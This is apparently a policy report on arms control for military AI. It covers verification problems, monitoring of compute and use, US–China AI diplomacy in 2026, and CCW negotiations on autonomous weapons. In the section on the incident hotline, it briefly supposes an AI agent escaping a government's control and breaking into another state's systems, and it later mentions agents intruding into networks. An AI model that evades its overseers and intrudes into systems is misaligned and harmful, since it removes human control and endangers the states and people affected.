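States do not decide independently, because they often face the same pressures and one violation can lead to others. If all parties always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would stay at 98 per cent however many there were, but if one party violated the agreement, all of them would.

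Full compliance may also not be necessary. An agreement could survive cheating by one small state if the cheating didn't threaten other members enough to make them leave. Violations by the United States, China or Russia would be much harder to tolerate.

An agreement among fewer states is easier to keep but leaves more states unconstrained. Five leading powers could limit their own use of frontier models while other states kept using open models a few months behind. The five would accept this arrangement more readily for systems that need satellites and large staffs, which few other states have, than for cheap drones or cyber tools.

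## Arms control and verification

Arms control agreements limit which weapons states have or how they use them. They have worked for some weapons that rivals badly wanted, usually when each side could check that the other was complying. Checking is much harder for AI, because the same model that runs an office assistant can also help pick targets.

### Why rivals accept limits

Two states may both want a weapon but be better off if neither has it. If each builds it mainly to match the other, both spend money without becoming safer. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once because their supporters rarely shared a single one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which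 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Some Americans saw it as a step towards smaller arsenals. Others thought it would discourage a first strike by leaving both sides exposed to retaliation, and some wanted to limit Soviet defences while American missiles improved.

Support for limits on AI could be mixed. China and the United States both have reason to fear a war started by a software error. The United States might favor a cap on computing power because it would preserve the American lead, but China might refuse it for the same reason.

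Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while China and Russia want to overturn the status quo. The 1972 treaty is evidence against this, since the Soviet Union hardly shared American goals either. But the expiration of New START in February 2026 supports his view, as it was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a less absolute obstacle, in which each side may hold out for better terms even when both would gain from a deal.

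### The transparency problem

Rivals willing to make a deal still have to check each other's compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this is the main impediment to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that the information used to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

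One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons. In 1999 the American press reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. US and British forces had bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998. A government with no banned weapons to hide could still have had good reason to keep such inspectors out.

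The reciprocity condition from the section on precedent can illustrate the problem. Take its values R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, and set δ at 0.8. Suppose that monitoring with a chance d of catching a violation also costs each state kd in every period of the agreement, because its rival learns things that would help in an attack. Restraint then holds if

4d(2 − kd) ≥ 2

| Cost of full exposure, k | Chances of detection at which restraint holds |
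|---|---|
| 0 | 25% or more |
| 1.8 | 38% to 73% |
| 2.5 | None |

In the middle row, weak monitoring fails because states still gain by cheating, and very thorough monitoring fails because it leaves the agreement with little value. In the last row, no amount of monitoring works, although both states would prefer mutual restraint if it required no inspections. The numbers are invented, but they show why better monitoring has to reduce k as well as raise d.

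Inspectors have verified compliance with an arms treaty before while learning little else about the missiles they inspected. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Inspectors have no instrument for AI equivalent to the neutron detectors used to verify nuclear arms agreements. Some researchers try to translate a neural network's inner workings into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would show only what a model can do, and a defence ministry could still use a harmless-looking model for a forbidden task.

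### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the transparency problem to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that two characteristics of a technology affect the chances of agreement. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Deeper integration exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement to inspectors. The prospects are worst when a technology is deeply integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

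The table applies the two variables to four things that an AI agreement might cover.

| Object | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, the same file serves both | Deep in both |
| Large computing clusters | They can see the building but not the work inside | Deep in the economy, growing in the military |
| Drones | Often for large armed drones, rarely for small ones | Deep in both for small drones |
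| Nuclear command systems | Yes, they have no civilian use | Deep in the military only |

Inspecting model weights creates a problem that inspecting missiles does not, because an inspector who can copy the weights can give the model's capabilities to their own state. A safer inspection might confirm which model a computer holds without letting the inspector copy it, but it would not show what officers use the model for.

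Large computing clusters are easier to find than small ones because they need big buildings, heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. It is difficult to tell whether the chips inside are being used to train a shopping assistant or to plan cyberattacks.

An inspector can recognise a large armed drone by its size and weapon mounts, but can't tell by looking whether a pilot or a program chooses its targets. Soldiers can turn a small commercial drone into a weapon by strapping explosives to it.

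Negotiators can easily define which nuclear command systems an agreement covers, but letting anyone inspect those systems is dangerous because their details would help an enemy plan a first strike. Nuclear command systems may also become harder to separate from other systems. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its sensors and forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, includes nuclear command and communications.

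### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have banned some weapons while requiring little or no formal inspection. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly used such weapons, but a Chinese state company was offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing another, which the Pentagon cancelled around the time of the agreement.

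The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind, but has no inspection system. It allows the lasers that armies valued most, including range-finders and those that guide bombs, even if these accidentally blind someone. Soldiers had plenty of other weapons for stopping an enemy. Doctors could probably have recognised a pattern of laser injuries to the eye, so widespread cheating would have been hard to hide.

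The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which armies already had in huge numbers when it was signed. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but the treaty still changed what many armies did. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, including over a million destroyed by Finland, which shares a long border with Russia.

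Russia's use of mines in Ukraine led five of its neighbours to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

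A state can withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This restriction was meant to keep the ban in force when armies would most want to break it, but it also gave threatened states a reason to leave before a war began. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation, which the treaty does not provide for.

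| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before an agreement | Very little | Very wide | Wide for decision support, limited for drones that search alone |
| Military value | Modest, with good substitutes | High for defending a long border | High for targeting and cyber operations |
| Evidence of a violation | Eye injuries | Mines in the ground | Often none |
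| Major powers | China, Russia and the United States joined | All three stayed out | All three would matter |

The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can give up a narrow use of a technology while keeping the rest. They could do the same with AI, for example by banning software from ordering a nuclear launch. It is too late to act before targeting software and drones that steer themselves to a chosen target are widely used, but it may not be too late for large swarms that choose their own targets.

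The landmine ban is a better guide to how a broad AI treaty would hold up under military pressure. A state facing a stronger enemy outside the treaty would want to leave, as Finland did with the landmine ban. It could also rearm faster than Finland, because it could reinstall a deleted program from a hidden copy in minutes, while a million mines take time to manufacture.

### Monitoring computing power

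Officials cannot tell a model's purpose from outside, so some proposals call for monitoring the chips used to train it. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one method. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the chips' owner would declare its training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would then collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the declared training to check whether the results matched the snapshots.

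If 1 per cent of the chips had saved snapshots from undeclared training, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent had, inspectors would need to sample 2,995 for the same chance. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about. A state could hide some chips, rent others abroad or divide the work among sites too small to attract attention. Export records and satellite images of power use would, however, make a very large cluster difficult to hide.

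This method could detect the training of a new frontier model but would be of little help in detecting the military use of a finished one. The sixteen Nvidia H100s that one Chinese military unit asked for in 2025 draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

Gupta and Reddie's objection to treating computing power as a measure of danger applies here too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than it takes to train Ukraine's small drone models. Gupta and Reddie add that computing limits are easy to renegotiate for commercial reasons. In January 2025 the US government issued a framework limiting exports of chips and model weights, but within four months it announced plans to rescind the framework. That December it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers.

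Gupta and Reddie would instead test what systems can do. A test might measure how well software recognises military targets when its sensors work badly, and would specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware. If it showed that ordinary chips were enough for a dangerous task, officials would change the export limits. Independent evaluators would run the tests, because companies might design tests to suit themselves.

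Their objection is strongest for drones and weaker for large-scale cyber operations, and they do not claim that computing is irrelevant. Their alternative suits one government regulating its own companies better than two rivals checking each other. Neither army would hand over its real targeting software, because test results would reveal its weaknesses, and either could submit a weaker version instead.

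### Limiting uses instead of models

An agreement could let states own any model but restrict how they use it. They might promise, for instance, to have a person approve every attack on people, or never to use an AI agent to attack a hospital's network. Such limits address the harm more directly than a computing threshold does, and they cover small models as well as frontier ones.

Sealed records would be one way to check the first promise. Every time an officer approved an attack, the system would save the time, the evidence and the decision. It would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and send only that code to the other side. After a disputed attack, the state would hand over the record, and its rival could check it against the code.

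This would reveal a record that someone changed or invented after the attack, while keeping thousands of other records secret. It would not reveal a false entry made at the time or a second, undeclared system. It also would not ensure that the officer's check was careful, although an approval given two seconds after the software's recommendation would look suspicious.

Weapons recovered in war also provide evidence. Ukraine recovered Russian V2U drones that had no modem, which showed outsiders that no operator could control them in flight. Armies could not easily prevent such discoveries, because attack drones often crash in enemy territory. But this evidence becomes available only after a state has used the weapon, and it reveals nothing about software in a headquarters.

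### Promising not to exploit a lead

A state could also limit itself without waiting for a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States has far more powerful AI than its rivals. They worry that a rival might attack first if it believed the United States would use this lead to destroy it as a state. They propose that the United States convincingly show its rivals that it would not do this.

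Proposals include two kinds of mechanism, costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals are actions that would be damaging for a government with aggressive plans, such as a public promise that would hurt its reputation if broken. Foreclosure guarantees would make the aggression difficult or impossible. One specific suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave.

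Two problems make such promises hard to believe. In what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country once it has become overwhelmingly powerful. In the type shift problem, a government that means its promise may later change its mind or lose office. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

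Promises of restraint can still help prevent war if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then destroy it. The combined risk is 15 per cent. If the rival would start a war to avoid any risk above 10 per cent, a promise that halved the last probability would lower the risk to 7.5 per cent and prevent the war. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same promise would lower the risk only from 50 to 25 per cent, still above its threshold. Patell and Guest likewise find restraint more feasible when the adversary is uncertain.

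A rival could observe a public promise, a new law or a reorganised military, but not whether a secret unit had retrained a model without the restriction. The strategy also addresses only threats to a state's survival, so it would leave the United States free to use AI for most of the targeting and hacking it does now.

### Human control of nuclear launch as a first agreement

The nuclear powers could begin with a treaty requiring human control of nuclear launch, which most of them have already pledged to maintain. The treaty would make these pledges a shared obligation, and might require each party to explain its procedures or demonstrate part of them in an exercise.

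Outsiders could detect very little. They might notice that an exercise contradicted a published procedure, but they would not see the software that sorts warning data or recommends a response. A state could nominally comply with the rule by having an officer approve every response the software recommended.

A rule against automating nuclear launch decisions may not need much verification among confident nuclear powers, whose leaders want to keep those decisions anyway. If cheating brings little gain, even a low chance of detection is enough to satisfy the reciprocity condition. But the states most tempted to automate a launch have the strongest reason to refuse the treaty or cheat on it.

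### Confidence-building measures

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think it may be too early for binding AI arms control. They cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead the development of AI, it requires less physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The pace of change is a serious problem for any treaty that names particular models, because those models could be obsolete before the treaty came into force.

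Some proposals favor confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Governments might tell each other how they test military AI or which uses they rule out. Intelligence or a recovered weapon could expose a false account, but a government could also leave out its most sensitive systems.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in inventing the missing verification methods. This would help if the obstacle is mainly technical. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that a method also has to protect military secrets, so researchers would need to work with people who know what an army can safely reveal.

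### The US–China incident channel

A hotline is a confidence-building measure for emergencies. Washington and Moscow set up the first one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. If an AI agent escaped one government's control and broke into another's systems, the first government could use a hotline to explain what had happened before the second mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

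A hotline helps only if the sender knows about the incident and chooses to report it, and the receiver believes the message. Suppose a government whose power grid has failed thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the cause was an accident. If its rival would always call after an accident, but would also call and falsely claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks, a call raises that chance to only 57 per cent. If the rival would make false claims after only one attack in ten, a call would raise it to 87 per cent. The caller could make its message more convincing by sending technical logs, but these might reveal how its systems work.

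On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate US–China dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, but neither measure limited any weapons. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

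In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that the US and China would each first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He thought these would probably include an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo thought the planned channel could be useful even in tense periods, but only if it protected sensitive information.

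A crisis communication channel also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff might survive a dispute better than one between ministers, though nobody has tested this for AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes one version of the rule in which humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another in which "no major military operation" would begin without a human. Bessent also said in November that the two countries expected to exchange good practices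 for testing advanced models before release, according to the newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The first version could restrict individual attacks, but Bessent did not say what it would require a person to do. A general who orders an offensive would satisfy the second version, even if thousands of drones then chose their own targets. The American campaign in Iran would also have complied with the second version, since people ordered it.

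The Chinese account was vaguer and did not mention a specific military agreement. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. As of 20 November, the White House had not published its own account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

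Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. That dialogue could cover human control of nuclear launch. Talks on limiting arsenals seem further away. China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage.

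Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China opposed the move. Such controls may slow a rival, but they also give it a reason to hide where its chips are, which would make a later agreement on computing power harder to verify. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

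## Negotiations on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

China and the United States discuss military AI mostly with each other, but both also take part in talks on autonomous weapons with Russia, India, Israel and more than 100 other states. The talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on some principles for their use. Two months later they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

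### How the convention works

The CCW is a short general treaty with separate protocols attached. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and binds only the states that accept it. Even if all 128 parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia could decline to join it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This gives the most influence to states that are willing to go without an agreement. If the talks fail, Austria does not get the new rules it wants, while Russia keeps the freedom it already has, so Austria has more reason to compromise.

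Supporters of the consensus rule say it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. Singapore told a preparatory meeting in September that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the most capable states stayed out (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, and informal meetings of experts led to a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. In 2023 the parties gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted different outcomes could work on the same text.

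### What the experts adopted

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gives the date of adoption as Friday 4 September 2026. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting finish its work after its last day has passed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with several earlier drafts that have different wording and paragraph numbers.

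The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems by what they can do. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The designers' intent and the system's main function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to include these criteria but did not adopt them.

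The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified, such as one particular formation. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the system selects which tanks to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. By implication, a weapon that can attack only a formation people have chosen does not count. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes nearly the same distinction.

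The text restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Most of this repeats existing law, and the ICRC complained that the report does not turn general rules into specific guidance for people who develop and use these weapons. France still saw clear prohibitions in the text, alongside regulations for other systems, but Cuba thought it no longer reflected that two-part approach.

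The third element requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. An officer could presumably meet the requirement by limiting a weapon's search area before launch, without watching the attack.

Delegates argued at length over how much control people should have over autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of the September meetings, records Singapore's objection to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC agreed that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon itself,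 but said that people have to control the weapon's effects in each attack and that the measures for doing so should not be optional. Canada wanted the measures to depend on context and did not regard them as duties that all apply at once.

The remaining elements, on risk and responsibility, call for states to make sure that people can understand how a weapon works in different circumstances and what effects to expect. The chair had softened this point on 3 September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands. The text also calls for measures against bias and affirms that people cannot transfer accountability for their decisions to a machine.

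None of this is legally binding. Türkiye put on record that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has. It also said that nobody should read the text as requiring states to share source code.

### What the negotiators took out

The clearest comparison is with the draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
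|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ban on using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Left out |
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law | Left out |
| Duty to take the rules into account in design and development | Left out |
| "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Left out |
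| A weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention | Left out |
| New legal review after significant modifications | Left out |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which state asked for each change. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said that some of the gaps, including the review of modified weapons, remained because the group had not had enough time to reach consensus on them.

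Israel supported the new word order in "control and human judgment" because it thought people were likely to read the old phrase as a demand for continuous control. Britain also supported the change, while Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new.

The chair removed the duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons. According to a second United Nations transcript, some delegations, which he did not name, rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already have. He suggested that future negotiations could return to the subject. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

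Human Rights Watch may slightly overstate the change when it also says that the final text covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier versions covered all international law. The chair and Brazil both describe the standard as the international law applicable in armed conflict, which could include some human rights duties that continue during war. The United States seems to have proposed this phrase, which is close to the convention's preamble. Bangladesh had wanted a broader reference so that nobody could read the text as excluding human rights law or the law on when states may use force.

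The report also no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said that most of these had been in all previous versions, but the December draft does not contain them. According to Ireland, they appeared in a later draft, dated 5 June 2026. Traceability would have been particularly useful for arms control because it means being able to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something. Without such records, a state accused of an unlawful attack has little evidence to give investigators.

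### Applying the definition to three weapons

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Israel's Harpy homes in on radar signals. Its crew chooses the area and the type of radar, but the weapon finds the individual radar itself, so it is an autonomous weapon under the characterisation. A loitering munition whose pilot picks every target on a video screen does not count unless its software could also pick targets. The Turkish Kargu-2 would count if it can do what the UN panel on Libya described, even if an army only ever flew it manually.

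A warship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode detects an incoming missile, determines whether it is a threat and fires. It therefore counts as an autonomous weapon under the characterisation, even though a sailor supervises it and can switch it off. If the gun's range is 1.5 kilometres and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the sailor has five seconds to act before the missile hits. This short window supports Singapore's argument against requiring continuous human control. The gun remains legal, because the characterisation only determines which weapons the other elements apply to.

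The third case is a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, as most AI-guided drones in Ukraine do. It falls outside the characterisation because its software, like that of Russia's Molniya, only tracks the target.

A drone with target recognition is harder to classify. The Ukrainian module ZIR finds possible targets, and a pilot confirms or rejects them. If the drone could attack without the pilot's approval, it is an autonomous weapon even while the army requires that approval. An engineer could presumably add or remove that ability with a software update.

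The emphasis on capability prevents a government from exempting a weapon by promising to use it only in manual mode. But it also covers weapons that almost nobody wants to ban, such as ships' guns. A future treaty would have to exempt these weapons or regulate them lightly.

China's 2022 definition of unacceptable weapons would cover none of the three, because one of its requirements is that the weapon can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

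### Who wants new law

At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria called for a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It wanted a mandate to negotiate and said "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". The ICRC's delegate said the expert group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ban on targeting people would go well beyond existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers. Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly attacked after detecting vehicles and civilians, shows why the ICRC opposes using software to select people as targets.

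Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons can reduce harm, but offered no evidence at the meeting. It accepted the need for human control but said that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Under such a rule, Russia could count the limits it sets on a V2U before launch as human control.

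The United States has also argued that existing law suffices, ThePrint reported during the March 2026 talks. It has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In September it was more conciliatory and praised the new text. It asked for more time for "further elaborating and clarifying how IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply". It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement the law.

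Israel and India were more guarded, and neither told the September meeting outright that existing law is enough. Israel stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of what the parties had agreed. In the earlier drafting debate, it had warned against "importing obligations from other legal regimes" into a text on armed conflict. India wanted the group to keep deliberating long enough to work systematically, and said "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". It did not rule out an instrument that took account of states' different security situations.

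China welcomed the report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say whether it wanted a treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute IFRI calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no practical weapon qualifies lets China support a ban without giving much up.

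### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions. The figures below come from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. The October 2026 vote presumably also took place there, because the Assembly usually takes up these resolutions in December.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
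|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements in Geneva |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The vote totals have barely changed, although the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained. India, which had voted against in 2023, did not do so in 2026.

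Voting for a resolution commits a government to little. By early September 2026, only 76 states had said in the Geneva process that they supported starting negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the 128 CCW parties, a narrow majority. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties in August. Support was growing, but under the consensus rule a majority could not open negotiations.

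### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a major conference every five years to review the convention and consider new protocols. Before the one that opened on 16 November, seven states proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

Russia stalled the week-long conference on its first morning. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which kept the parties from adopting an agenda. After six hours of informal consultations, the conference president still had no solution. The Straits Times reports that campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

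The talks ended on the morning of 21 November after running through the night. According to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Russia had prolonged them to resist stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules either. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although its army relies heavily on drones.

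The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not agree to make it binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. UN bodies often use that verb for drafting a treaty, so Austria can read the mandate as permission to write one, while Russia can read it as permission to write a declaration. The dispute over whether the accord will be binding, which the 2023 mandate also left unresolved, will therefore continue for two more years.

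The mandate is still somewhat stronger than the previous one, because the group now has to work on an accord, not just a list of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start in 2026. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Beatrice Fihn of the legal advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road". In September, the United States had asked for a mandate of several years with more time for legal and technical questions, and the mandate is closer to that request than to the proposal by the seven states.

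Russia resists a protocol on autonomous weapons, which could cause it trouble even if it chose not to join. Other governments could condemn its weapons by an agreed standard, and suppliers might refuse to sell it components. If enough states followed the protocol's rules over time, lawyers could also argue that the rules had become customary law.

### Where a treaty could come from

The CCW remains the only route that both the main military powers and many supporters of a treaty say they prefer. If the parties adopted a protocol by 2028, it would probably contain only terms they found tolerable. It might settle definitions, require some minimum tests and give armies a common vocabulary for their manuals. A ban on weapons that target people seems unlikely, since Russia or the United States could block it.

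Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a special conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one. But the article requires the conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so the majority probably could not get a protocol adopted over objections.

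The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations and vote again to adopt the resulting treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. China abstained but joined in 2020, which shows that a military power can later join a treaty it did not vote for. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

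Support for negotiating in the General Assembly may be weaker than the large majorities in New York suggest. South Africa wants a treaty but warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW, because separate talks could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also opposed splitting the work between forums. Some governments that vote for a resolution might therefore vote against using the Assembly to negotiate, at least until the CCW's new mandate runs out in 2028.

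The third option is a separate treaty among willing states, as with landmines in 1997. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, took this route when the CCW made little progress. They started in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. China, Russia and the United States did not join. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, partly because of political pressure, so the treaty may have had some effect in countries that did not join. But Russia has used these weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023.

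A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include both of the bans the ICRC has proposed, since no opponent could veto them. Most of the states it directly bound would not be leading developers of these weapons, but it could also affect what those states buy from other countries and the policies of companies based there. For a state that borders Russia, such a treaty would raise the same problem as the landmine ban did for Finland and the Baltic states.

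None of these routes would cover most decision-support systems unless the negotiators chose a much broader subject. The definition agreed in September covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Maven and Lavender fall outside it because they only recommend targets. A treaty with the ICRC's full list of bans would therefore have left the United States free to use Claude in Iran as it did. Such a treaty would also not cover AI agents that break into computer networks, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons.

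Governments could address targeting software in the separate UN talks on military AI, but the United States voted against the 2025 resolution that arranged them. Governments could also require minimum checks before an officer approves a recommended target. Such a rule would restrict a practice several armies already rely on, so it would probably meet at least as much resistance as the proposed rules on autonomous weapons.
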